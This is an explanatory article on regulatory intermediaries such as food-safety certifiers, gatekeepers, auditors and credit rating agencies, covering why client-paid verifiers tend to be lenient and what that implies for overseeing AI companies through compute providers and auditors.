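# Regulatory intermediaries: when auditors, banks, insurers and suppliers enforce rules well, and what that implies for AI

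## The three-party model of regulation

A regulatory intermediary is a third party that helps a rule-maker change how people or firms behave. Examples include auditors who certify factories, banks that check where their customers' money comes from, and insurers that set safety conditions for a policy. Governments rely on intermediaries because inspectors are few and because a private company often already has the information or leverage an inspector would need. Researchers now propose similar roles in artificial intelligence for licensed auditors, companies that rent out computing power, insurers and investors. How well they would do the job depends largely on what they would gain or lose by being strict.

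Imported food in the United States is one example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most of the country's food supply, recognises accreditation bodies, which judge whether auditors are competent. Those bodies accredit certification bodies, most of them outside the United States, which audit foreign food facilities and issue certificates to those that pass. The agency's page on the *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program* lists two uses for a certificate. Importers who buy from certified facilities can qualify for faster entry at the border, and in rare cases the FDA can require a certificate before it admits a potentially harmful food. The FDA is the regulator, the foreign facility is the target, and the accreditation and certification bodies are both intermediaries. No auditor visits the importer, who has a commercial reason to want certified suppliers.

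The agency's own inspectors could not check as much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Food Safety* (2025) that the FDA averaged 917 foreign inspections a year between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, against an annual target of 19,200 under the Food Safety Modernization Act. The agency did 1,727 in its best year, and it regards the target as unachievable. In July 2024 it had 432 investigators for domestic and foreign work combined. ProPublica found that foreign inspections have since dropped to historic lows, which about two dozen current and former officials blamed on staffing cuts.

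Certification bodies in the programme must conduct unannounced audits and notify the FDA if they find a condition that could cause a serious risk to public health, according to the agency's summary of the *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification*. The facility pays for the audit. The federal conflict-of-interest rule, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids the auditor's staff to accept gifts from the facility, except an inexpensive lunch on the premises if it helps the audit proceed. The rule does not treat the certification body's fee as a conflict of interest if the facility pays it after the body completes the report or issues the certificate, whichever is later. The body must also publish the payment dates on its website. These provisions address payments made before a verdict, but do much less about the auditor's interest in being hired again.

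### The model and its vocabulary

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, gave arrangements of this kind a common description. Scholars had usually treated regulation as a relationship between two parties, a regulator (R) that makes a rule and a target (T) that must follow it. The three authors put an intermediary (I) between them and called the result the regulator–intermediary–target, or RIT, model:

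R → I → T

The model's definition of an intermediary covers any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour. The regulator need not be a state. Fairtrade International, for example, writes voluntary standards for producers and contracts with a separate organisation, FLOCERT, to audit them. An intermediary also needs no formal agreement with the regulator. An agency may require companies to disclose their emissions because it expects campaigners to use the figures to put pressure on them. But the definition excludes middlemen whose work has no connection to a rule, so a bank is a regulatory intermediary when it must report suspicious payments, but not when it merely lends money.

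Analysts who use a principal–agent model ask whether the regulator (the principal) can keep the intermediary (its agent) to the task, and they tend to assume that the intermediary can manage the target. Those who use the RIT model examine the dealings between intermediary and target just as closely, and also follow the feedback that both send to the regulator.

According to Abbott and colleagues, regulators turn to intermediaries for four capacities that they lack or could supply only at greater cost. Operational capacity is the ability to do things in the field, which the FDA's shortage of inspectors limits. It includes access, since a private auditor can often get into a plant that a foreign government's official would struggle to enter. Expertise covers knowledge of the rules and of the target's business, including its accounting and production methods. Independence makes a monitor's findings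 credible. Legitimacy is an intermediary's standing with targets and the public, who may accept a verdict from a professional body more readily than the same verdict from a ministry.

An intermediary can have plenty of one capacity and little of another, and the same organisation may be well equipped for one industry and useless in another. Independence comes in degrees, and an auditor with no formal tie to a company may still depend on it for income. Intermediaries tend to gain access and expertise through long commercial dealings with an industry, but those dealings also make them less independent. A regulator that chooses the best-informed intermediary may therefore get one with a lot to lose by offending the target.

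Intermediaries work at every stage of a rule's life. They help firms comply by working out what a general requirement means for a particular factory, writing guides, training staff and advising on cheaper ways to meet the standard. They monitor compliance either by inspecting, as a police patrol does, or by waiting for complaints, as a fire station waits for an alarm. Some also enforce rules by publishing failures or withdrawing a label that a firm needs for its sales. They also tell the rule-maker which provisions are vague or impossible to check. FLOCERT does nearly all of this. It audits producers, interprets Fairtrade's standards, settles disputes over the label and advises on compliance. Combining these tasks is efficient, but it means that one organisation judges results it helped to produce.

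### Chains of intermediaries

The FDA's programme places one intermediary above another, and such chains are common. They provide someone to check the auditor, but that checker may need checking too, and Abbott and colleagues mention the danger of an infinite regress. In *The Taming of the Stew*, Lytton (2017) is more hopeful, arguing from a case study of food safety governance that a rule-maker can add intermediaries to control its existing ones without recreating the original problem one level up.

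That may be right, but only if somebody at the top of the chain supervises the bodies below with some care. In its notice of programme fees for fiscal year 2026, in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA assumes that it will monitor 10 percent of recognised accreditation bodies on site. It allows 38 hours to evaluate an accreditation body (22 reading records, 8 on site and 8 writing up) and spreads the cost over a five-year term of recognition. For a certification body it allows the same hours over four years. These are costing assumptions, not a record of actual supervision, and the FDA can also revoke a body's recognition or withdraw its accreditation. Still, 38 hours in five years is light. The law also lets the agency accredit certification bodies directly in limited circumstances, but as of July 2025 it had never done so. The programme continues on the same plan, and FDA (2026) announced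 the next year's fees in July.

Abbott and colleagues give a grimmer example from private regulation. Accredited private auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it caught fire in 2012. The regulatory chain was in place, but the certification did not protect the people inside.

### Four forms of capture

Scholars of regulation speak of capture when an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Abbott and colleagues widen the term to cover any case where one regulatory actor dominates another so much that the other can no longer do its regulatory work freely. Capture can happen in more ways when there are three parties, and Abbott and colleagues single out four.

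| Who captures whom | Example |
|---|---|
| Target captures regulator | Food producers persuade an agency to adopt the rules that suit them |
| Target captures intermediary | A factory owner lets an auditor know that a rival firm would pass the plant |
| Intermediary captures regulator | Inspection firms press for rules they can check from documents, because desk audits cost them less than site visits |
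| Regulator captures intermediary | An agency sets up a compliant monitoring body to give the impression of action |

A target's influence over an intermediary matters most for private enforcement. When this influence comes from selecting or paying the intermediary, it is usually called client capture. It most often works through intermediary shopping, in which the target chooses the auditor or rater that will judge it most leniently. Knowing that the client can leave is enough to make an auditor lenient, even without a bribe.

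Adding an intermediary can protect a regulator from capture or expose it further. A target has a harder job if it must win over both the agency and the auditor, each watching the other, than if it deals with the agency alone. But when several certifiers compete and the target can choose among them, it needs to find only one that is friendly. Professional reputation, compulsory rotation of auditors and accreditation may reduce the risk. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), the same authors' closing essay for the volume, returns to who selects the intermediary, and how, as one of the main lessons for policy.

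Control by the regulator is harder to judge. An agency that controls its auditors tightly may prevent them from gradually siding with the companies they inspect, but it may also destroy the neutrality that made those companies willing to let them in.

### Gatekeepers and enforcer-firms

Legal scholars had been studying part of this problem since the 1980s under another name. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit a wrong nor profit most from it but could have prevented it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He called one version of this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Unlike a whistleblower, who discloses the misconduct, a gatekeeper withholds something the wrongdoer needs, such as a signature on the accounts. Kraakman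 treated gatekeeper liability as one enforcement device among others, with costs and practical limits.

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) pointed out that this literature had concentrated on firms at the edge of the economy that provide supporting services. Regulators had meanwhile begun to require some of the largest companies in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals to police the businesses they deal with. Van Loo calls these companies enforcer-firms. They must write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure or punish partners that break the law.

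Van Loo distinguishes auditors from enforcer-firms by which side is the client. An auditor's main sanction is to refuse its approval, and the audited company can respond by taking its business elsewhere. An enforcer-firm is usually the customer of the company it polices, or at least a partner that company can hardly do without, so its threat to leave may be devastating. Van Loo does not endorse the model, which he considers too new and too little studied, and he warns that a badly designed version would create a large area of unaccountable private power. His point about clients is useful well beyond his cases because it draws attention to which party could more easily do without the other.

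### Three kinds of intermediary

Sorting intermediaries by their ties to the target helps predict how lenient they will be. Some sell a judgement about the target, some sell it a good or service it needs, and others would lose money if it failed.

Verifiers are the auditors, raters and certifiers. They sell an opinion about the target, very often to the target itself, which gives them a reason to be lenient in order to win the next contract. Leniency also puts a verifier's reputation at risk, because a certificate that everybody receives eventually loses its value. But that damage is slow and uncertain, whereas losing a client hurts immediately.

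Suppliers under a duty are businesses that the law obliges to screen the people they serve. Banks are the standard case. Airlines are another, since they must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses both as precedents in arguing for legal duties on compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for training and running AI models. These providers would have to keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off. A supplier of this sort has some of the enforcer-firm's power, because the customer needs what it sells. But the target pays the intermediary, as it does with an auditor. The supplier loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer, while most of the harm from a customer it should have refused falls on other people. Reputation does less to correct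 this than it does for a verifier, because lax checks make a certificate less valuable but don't make a rented server work any worse.

Holders of financial risk include insurers, lenders and shareholders. *Liability Insurers As Regulatory Intermediaries in the Food Safety System* (Lytton, 2015) applies the three-party framework to the companies that insure food businesses against claims. An insurer that will have to pay for an outbreak of food poisoning has its own money at stake, which seems to give it a better motive for strictness than an auditor has. But the insurer can tolerate the danger if the premium covers the expected claims, and it has no financial reason to prevent harm that the policyholder will never have to pay for. Shareholders have even less reason to be cautious, because a risky course that succeeds raises the value of their shares, while much of the damage from one that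 fails may harm people outside the company.

Some companies fit more than one of these kinds, and some are both intermediary and target. Heim and colleagues observe that some AI firms run their own data centres and that others have close partnerships with a large compute provider. If compute providers had a duty to police their customers, a firm that runs its own data centres would have to police itself.

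## When an intermediary will enforce, and when its refusal matters

Lawmakers usually try to prevent misconduct by punishing the person who commits it, so they need a reason to punish anyone else. One reason is that the wrongdoer may be unable to pay. Somebody with savings of $10,000 has no more to fear from a $10 million judgment than from a $10,000 one. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) surveys the economic case for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs, much of which rests on the fact that employees can do more harm than they can pay for. An employer who must pay the difference has a motive to supervise. Another reason is that wrongdoers may be hard to find. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain 2006) recounts how the internet let individuals do substantial harm from a distance with little risk of being identified, so regulators turned to the companies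 that carried or hosted the material.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Such reasons justify looking for a third party, but they don't show that one will be of any use. Kraakman therefore set four conditions in his 1986 article, which Zittrain quotes. Gatekeeper liability is appropriate when:

1. the misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it;
2. gatekeepers have no private incentive to prevent it, or too weak a one;
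3. gatekeepers are able and willing to stop it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers";
4. the law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

He also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper who must be suspicious becomes harder for everyone to deal with.

The second condition excludes markets in which gatekeepers already screen well without liability. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, argues that contracts alone often give certifiers enough reason to screen products accurately, although markets may fail. Where contracts are enough, liability mostly adds expense. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the gatekeeper must want to stop the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer must have no alternative to that gatekeeper.

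A gatekeeper's refusal is useful only if the target needs what the gatekeeper withholds, whereas a whistleblower's report to a prosecutor is just as useful however many other auditors the target could hire. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) says a gatekeeper first presses its client in private for a correction and, if that fails, usually resigns without telling anyone why.

An American auditor whose client will not remedy illegal acts must both resign and disclose them. Auditors have made few reports under the 1995 statute that expanded this duty. Cunningham cites two possible explanations from the legal scholar John Coffee, that auditors met few real problems or that they found self-interested reasons to keep quiet. Cunningham adds a more charitable one, that auditors got their clients to correct the problem first. The number of reports alone is not enough to tell which explanation is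 right.

### Hamdani's objection

Kraakman's fourth condition concerns the cost of detecting misconduct. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) describes a cost that arises even if the gatekeeper detects nothing. Hamdani wrote after the collapse of the energy company Enron, when there was wide agreement that accountants, lawyers and underwriters should face more liability for their clients' frauds. A gatekeeper that faces more liability will charge more, and the higher price may drive away only the law-abiding clients while the crooks stay.

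Strict liability, which makes a gatekeeper pay for a client's wrongdoing however careful the gatekeeper was, can drive away honest clients and leave the crooked ones. In a hypothetical example, a gatekeeper has 100 clients, ten of them crooked, and cannot tell which. Each crooked client costs it $2 million on average, so it adds $200,000 to every client's fee to cover the $20 million total. If the service was worth only $150,000 more than the old fee to each honest client, all 90 leave. The ten crooks then have to cover the $20 million themselves, at $2 million each, and they will stay if each expects to make $3 million from fraud.

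Liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, so Hamdani did not conclude that they should escape it. If the gatekeeper in the example could identify and expel nine of the ten crooks, the surcharge on the remaining 91 clients would be about $22,000 (plus the cost of the screening), and the honest clients would stay. The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on how well a gatekeeper can tell honest clients from crooks. A negligence rule, under which the gatekeeper pays only if it failed to take reasonable steps, raises the price less, but it requires a court to decide what was reasonable.

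### The willingness test

Two tests condense these arguments, one for the intermediary's motives and one for its power over the target. The notation is this reference's own summary and comes from neither Kraakman nor Hamdani. On the first test, an intermediary enforces a rule when

q(L + R) > m + λπ

The left side is what the intermediary can expect to lose by being lax: q is the chance that somebody discovers its laxity, L is the legal penalty, and R is the value of the reputation it would lose. The right side is the cost of being strict: m is the cost of checking the target, λ is the chance that a strict intermediary loses the client, and π is the profit the client brings.

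Suppose a lax auditor has a 5 percent chance of being caught, which would cost it $50 million in penalties and lost reputation. The expected cost of being lax is $2.5 million. A strict auditor spends $0.5 million on checking and has an 80 percent chance of losing a client worth $5 million in profit, for an expected cost of $4.5 million. The auditor therefore does better by being lax.

| Case | Cost of laxity | Cost of strictness | Cheaper course |
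|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, q = 5% | $2.5m | $4.5m | Laxity |
| q rises to 10% | $5m | $4.5m | Strictness |
| Checking becomes free | $2.5m | $4m | Laxity |
| λ falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | $2.5m | $2m | Strictness |
| Client's profit falls to $2m | $2.5m | $2.1m | Strictness |

Paying for the auditor's checks makes no difference here, because the cost of checking is small compared with the cost of losing the client. A regulator would do better to make it harder for the client to leave, or to make laxity more likely to be discovered. It could also raise the penalty, but at a 5 percent chance of discovery, L and R would have to total more than $90 million, and a small audit firm may not have that much to lose.

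The chance of discovery, q, is the product of several chances. Suppose that one client in five breaks the rule, half of the breaches come to light, and somebody traces half of those back to the auditor. Together these give the 5 percent of the starting case. If investigators looked into the auditor's part every time a breach came to light, q would double to 10 percent and the auditor would do better to be strict, even though clients broke the rule just as often and their breaches were no easier to find.

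A regulator can also overlook λ when designing an arrangement. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with a privacy settlement. *The New Gatekeepers* points out that the order did not prevent Facebook from replacing an auditor that refused to sign.

### The leverage test

An intermediary may be willing to refuse and still achieve nothing. Its refusal changes the target's conduct only if complying is better for the target than either going elsewhere or going without. Cunningham makes this point with the gatekeeping metaphor, saying that there has to be a gate and no other way through.

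Suppose a factory would have to spend $3 million to meet a safety standard and would lose $20 million in sales without a certificate. If every certifier refuses to pass it as it is, the factory will spend the $3 million. But if one rival will certify it unchanged for an extra $200,000, the factory will pay the rival, and the strict certifier will lose a client without making the factory any safer.

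The lax rival also weakens the certifier's motive to be strict. If the client had nowhere else to go, λ would be close to zero and strictness would cost only the $0.5 million spent on checking. In the auditor's example, strictness would then pay at any chance of discovery above 1 percent. With a lax rival and λ at 0.8, the chance has to exceed 9 percent. At 5 percent, the same law and penalties could sustain either a market of strict auditors or a market of lax ones, depending on what each auditor expects of the others. The strict market is more fragile, because the first firm to relax would keep its own clients happy and might also win other firms' clients, a gain that the formula leaves out.

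A refusal may achieve little when users have alternatives, as online file-sharing shows. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed software people used to copy music and films. Zittrain observes that the company's defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. The newest programs of the time often had no central website or service that a court could hold responsible and shut down. Proposals to regulate AI through suppliers of computing power rely on the opposite situation, in which a few companies control something hard to replace.

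A firm may also lose little by going without a certificate. A foreign food facility that loses its certificate under the FDA's programme can usually keep exporting to the United States. Its importers lose only their faster entry at the border, which may or may not be worth the cost of making the plant cleaner.

An intermediary may also have leverage but be unwilling to use it. Facebook could have cut off any app developer's access to its users. When its chief executive appeared before the Senate in 2018, the main issue was the company's failure to restrain such outsiders, above all Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gained access to millions of users' accounts.

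### Seeing the breach and knowing the rule

An intermediary that spends m will often fail to find the breach or to recognise it as one, and the formula doesn't account for this. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira, 2024) cites a study in which outside auditors had discovered only 4 percent of detected occupational fraud cases. Auditors are not necessarily looking for fraud, and according to Cunningham their profession has long resisted committing to look for it. Gatekeepers fear that showing they can perform a task will make them legally liable for failing at it. Cunningham suggests keeping the existing penalties for gatekeepers who fail and adding rewards for those who succeed. In the formula, such a reward would offset part of the cost of being strict.

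The law may even penalise an intermediary for checking what its users do. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s about online services whose subscribers had posted damaging claims. CompuServe won because the court believed, wrongly as it turned out, that the company could not screen what users uploaded and so had no reason to know of the libel. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and removed objectionable posts, so the court treated it as a publisher, with heavier responsibility for the posts that remained. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive as a result. A 1996 statute superseded the Prodigy ruling.

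Economists have found the same problem inside companies. Kraakman summarises work by Jennifer Arlen, who showed that a firm under strict liability may monitor its employees too little, or not at all. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also produces evidence that will be used to convict the firm of the misconduct it doesn't deter. In the formula, checking can raise q. Remedies include a negligence rule that punishes the failure to monitor and a legal privilege for the results of internal audits.

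How much an intermediary sees depends on its relationship with the target. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, from chaperones, who know a client through long, close dealings and can supervise it more subtly. A bouncer needs a rule it can apply on the spot. An airline clerk, for example, can compare a passport with a face but could not judge whether a passenger was planning a fraud. Chaperones can work with vaguer rules, though their closeness to the client may weaken their judgement. Zittrain doubted that the operators of online bulletin boards could be chaperones, because they would have to assess the truth of whatever strangers posted.

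A vague rule affects an intermediary's motives as well as its competence. If nobody can say what adequate checking would have been, it is hard to show that an intermediary fell short, so q drops and leniency becomes safer. If the authorities punish any bad outcome, however careful the checking was, the intermediary has reason to protect itself by refusing or reporting far too much, as fined banks do. Gatekeepers may also put their effort into looking careful. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) says a well-recognised flaw of gatekeeper liability is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Paperwork that would satisfy a court is often cheaper than a search that would find the problem, and a regulator who sees only the paperwork will have trouble telling whether such a search took place.

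### Why reputation is often too weak

People who think that intermediaries need little supervision rely on R. In Cunningham's account of the theory, a gatekeeper with many clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for any one of them. The last row of the table supports this for a client worth $2 million. Victor Goldberg, another legal scholar, argued in 1988 that auditors' reputations made liability to third parties unnecessary.

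Large clients are a problem for the theory. Eckstein and Shapira mention a pharmaceutical company, caught offering kickbacks to doctors, that paid an outside lawyer up to $52 million to be its independent monitor. Another problem is that a reputation belongs to a whole profession as well as to a firm, so a careless member can benefit from the care that others take. It also isn't obvious what kind of reputation is profitable. Scholars disagree, for example, about whether corporate lawyers want investors to see them as vigilant or managers to see them as sympathetic.

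Eckstein and Shapira argue that outside compliance advisers do best when prosecutors think they are tough and managers know they are accommodating. These advisers are the law and accounting firms that companies hire to design systems for preventing wrongdoing, or to investigate it afterwards. Prosecutors and courts treat a company more favourably if it has used such advisers, so managers want a firm that outsiders regard as diligent. But managers whose pay depends on the current share price may not want that firm to stop a profitable breach, and they certainly don't want it to trace the blame to them. Hiring an accommodating firm with a reputation for diligence lets managers plead that they relied on expert advice, while the firm can say it relied on what they told it.

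An adviser can keep up two reputations only while outsiders cannot see its work. The managers who hired a poor adviser are best placed to expose it, but they have little reason to. Many are on friendly terms with the firm, and almost a third of chief financial officers at the largest American listed companies came from the big accounting firms that sell these services. If managers sued, the adviser could also reveal what they had known. Shareholders have more reason to sue, but the courts require them to set out specific facts suggesting that the adviser acted in bad faith, and those facts are usually in internal documents that shareholders cannot get.

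Auditors can escape the consequences when a company they audit fails. Managers at Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice-cream makers, had hired an outside firm to audit sanitation, and a vice-president regularly told the board that the audits had gone well. A listeria outbreak then killed several people. Shareholders sued the directors, who settled for $60 million, but the auditors suffered no harm. Much the same happened at Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened phony customer accounts. The bank's chief executive had to step down and thousands of employees lost their jobs, but the bank kept KPMG, its auditor for 85 years.

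Eckstein and Shapira conclude from such cases only that a level of accountability close to zero is probably too low. They do not accuse the advisers of malpractice, and they say that they cannot measure how common misconduct is or what the ideal level of accountability would be. That caution seems fair, because a handful of famous failures cannot show how often a diligent adviser quietly prevented one. They also acknowledge that managers and shareholders sometimes both profit when a company evades a rule, while the harm falls on people who breathe the pollution or lose their privacy. In those cases, giving shareholders more control over the adviser would not make the adviser stricter.

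The proposed remedies work mainly by making discovery more likely. Prosecutors would give a company credit for hiring outside experts only if those experts faced a real threat of liability or at least had to work transparently. Courts would let shareholders inspect documents about an adviser's work. The law would cap the damages advisers could owe, to avoid scaring them out of the business. The cap limits these damages (L), but an adviser whose chance of discovery is now negligible could still face a larger expected loss than before, because discovery would be more likely.

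## Why verifiers chosen and paid by their clients are lenient

A company that needs an audit, a rating or a certificate usually chooses and pays the firm that will judge it, and decides whether to hire that firm again. Governments accept this partly because it costs them nothing. But it also lets the client control how likely a strict verifier is to lose the business.

### How leniency spreads

Client capture can spread from one audit firm to the next. Suppose a firm records twenty violations at a factory, and the manager hears that a rival recorded only three at a similar plant nearby. The next year the manager hires the rival. The strict firm has lost years of fees, and its staff can guess why. They can compete by becoming less strict, which puts pressure on other firms to do the same. Once enough firms have relaxed, a manager can easily find a lenient auditor.

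The rule-maker sees only the certificate, so it can't easily stop verifiers from being lenient, and clients who want only the certificate have no reason to pay for a thorough check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants in the Indian state of Gujarat often paid less for a pollution audit than the readings cost to take, so auditors were probably not taking all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, recommends moving away from direct payment by the audited company before the auditing business grows much larger.

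### Deliberate shading and unconscious bias

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study how people make judgements, argued that most bad audits come from honest accountants who favour evidence for the client's preferred conclusion without noticing. They thought auditors who knowingly play down violations to keep a client were not the main problem. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published earlier in MIT Sloan Management Review, had already blamed biased judgement, not corruption, in a profession whose members are hired, paid and fired by the companies they audit.

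*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors are more lenient when they work for the company they audit. The participants were 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, and each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them and the others that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. No real client or fee was at stake, so the auditors had no commercial reason to favor either side. When the researchers asked what the correct figures would be, the answers differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

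Another of their experiments tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. The 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, played the buyer and seller of a fictitious firm and the agents advising them. The agents gave a public valuation, which they had reason to slant towards their own side. They then gave the experimenter a private one, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The private valuations were biased too, so the agents had apparently come to believe their slanted judgements. A bonus larger than $3 might have made them try harder, though.

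If the bias is sincere, penalties will do less than the willingness test implies. That test assumes the auditor knows she is being lax and weighs the chance of being caught, but an auditor who believes her own verdict makes no such calculation. The accounting professor James R. Martin, summarising the argument of Bazerman and his co-authors, says that disclosing the conflict of interest would not solve the problem either. Investors cannot work out how far to discount a biased opinion, and disclosure may make the auditor more biased. Stricter accounting standards would also do little, because even slight ambiguity leaves room for bias. Bazerman and his co-authors therefore wanted to remove the incentives that create the bias.

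Their argument fits checks that depend on judgment better than checks of simple facts. An auditor can sincerely overestimate the value of an asset that nobody trades, but an inspector who has tried a fire exit is much less likely to be sincerely wrong about whether it is locked.

### A model of ratings for sale

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, have long dominated the business. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for its own rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) presents a mathematical model of this market that separates two problems: agencies inflate their ratings, and issuers shop for the best one.

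In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency posts a fee, φ, and then studies the investment, which gives it a signal of whether the investment is good or bad. The signal is right with probability e. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published, so an unfavourable rating earns the agency nothing. If the investment later defaults, investors can tell whether the agency ignored a bad signal. If it did, they disregard its future ratings, which costs it ρ in lost profits.

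An agency with a bad signal can be honest and forgo the fee, or call the investment good and risk exposure. The investment really is bad with probability e, and then defaults with probability p, so the agency inflates the rating when

φ > epρ

Suppose the signal is right 80 percent of the time, a bad investment has a 25 percent chance of default, and exposure would cost the agency $10 million. The expected cost of inflating the rating is 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $2 million, so the agency will inflate it for any fee above that.

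In the model, some investors are trusting and take ratings at face value, while others are sophisticated and know that an agency with enough to gain will call everything good. An issuer will pay for an inflated rating only if there are enough trusting investors to sell to. In a boom, more investors are trusting, so issuers will pay more for inflated ratings. Defaults are also rarer, which lowers the agency's expected cost of inflating a rating. If p in the example falls to 10 percent, that cost drops from $2 million to $800,000. Ratings are therefore least reliable in booms, when investors are least inclined to question them. The model also predicts more inflated ratings for issuers that bring an agency large or repeated business.

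Competition between rating agencies can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each have an 80 percent chance of recognising a bad investment, and their errors are independent. If there were only one agency, the chance that it approves the investment would be 20 percent. With two, the chance that at least one approves it is 36 percent, and the issuer can buy that rating and decline the other. Sophisticated investors treat the missing rating as a bad sign, but trusting ones do not notice that it is missing.

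Competition also has a benefit, because two published ratings would give investors more information than one. But Bolton and colleagues find that over a wide range of conditions the market works better with one agency than with two, because issuers can shop for favourable ratings, not because the agencies are more dishonest. A second favourable rating adds less to the security's price than the first, so each of two competing agencies can charge less for inflating a rating than a monopolist could, although each probably also has less future profit to protect. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that corporate bond ratings got worse as Fitch became a stronger competitor to the other two agencies.

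Inflation and shopping are separate problems, so fixing one can leave the other in place. An agency that is paid in advance, whatever it concludes, has no reason to inflate its rating, but the issuer can still suppress a rating it dislikes unless the law requires publication of every rating it requests. An agency with a guaranteed fee may also do less work. The model probably overstates how effective reputation is, because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. In practice, the agency can usually claim an honest mistake.

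### Evidence from credit ratings

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans and bonds that a bank divides into layers, called tranches, and sells to investors. The safest tranches usually carry the top rating, AAA. Many of these tranches failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the rating agencies said they had made honest mistakes about a complicated product.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang tested that defence by comparing two departments of one large agency. The ratings team set the original rating and dealt with the banks that brought in the business. A surveillance team monitored each deal afterwards and did not have to win business. Both teams used the same risk model. Griffin and Tang focused on 355 CDOs for which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the original rating.

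The surveillance team's estimates were more pessimistic. Its measure of how much the assets in a pool would default together was 14.9 percent higher on average. It judged the assets to be at least one grade worse in 36.8 percent of CDOs, and at least one grade better in only 9.9 percent. The gap also appeared in pools that were nearly complete when rated, so assets that banks added later don't fully explain it. The collapse of the mortgage market in 2007 doesn't explain it either, since the differences were generally larger before that year. Tranches that the ratings team had treated more favourably than the surveillance team did were also more likely to be downgraded later.

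If the agency had strictly applied the surveillance team's figures, the share of a typical CDO rated AAA would have fallen only from 67.5 to 66 percent. But 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that would have failed the agency's own test, and the agency did not seem to act on the warning. The surveillance analysts may simply have been better at the work, though people in the industry generally believed that the ratings team had higher pay and more staff.

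Agencies also seem to have responded to each other's leniency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that Moody's and S&P raised ratings above what their own models supported when the other's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone would predict the opposite, since a single rating would often mean that the issuer had declined to buy a less favorable one. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded, but more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three. The results may be compatible, since one study looked at defaults and the other at downgrades. Some issuers may have shopped for ratings while agencies competed to please the rest.

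S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers allowed a more direct test of the effect of payment. Moody's had begun charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched, and then S&P's rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market could not easily explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

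Later studies compare issuer-paid and investor-paid rating agencies over the same period. Duflo and colleagues summarise work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, which compares S&P with the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, finds a drawback for borrowers too. When the issuer-paid rating is the more favourable of the two, some firms replace public bonds with loans from banks or other intermediaries.

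*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) gives perhaps the clearest evidence that rating agencies favour clients who have already hired them. It studies loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under one such loan, of $2.25 billion to The Walt Disney Company, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could have cost it up to $225,000 a year. The researchers could therefore follow the same borrower over time and see whether an agency hesitated when a downgrade would be expensive for its client.

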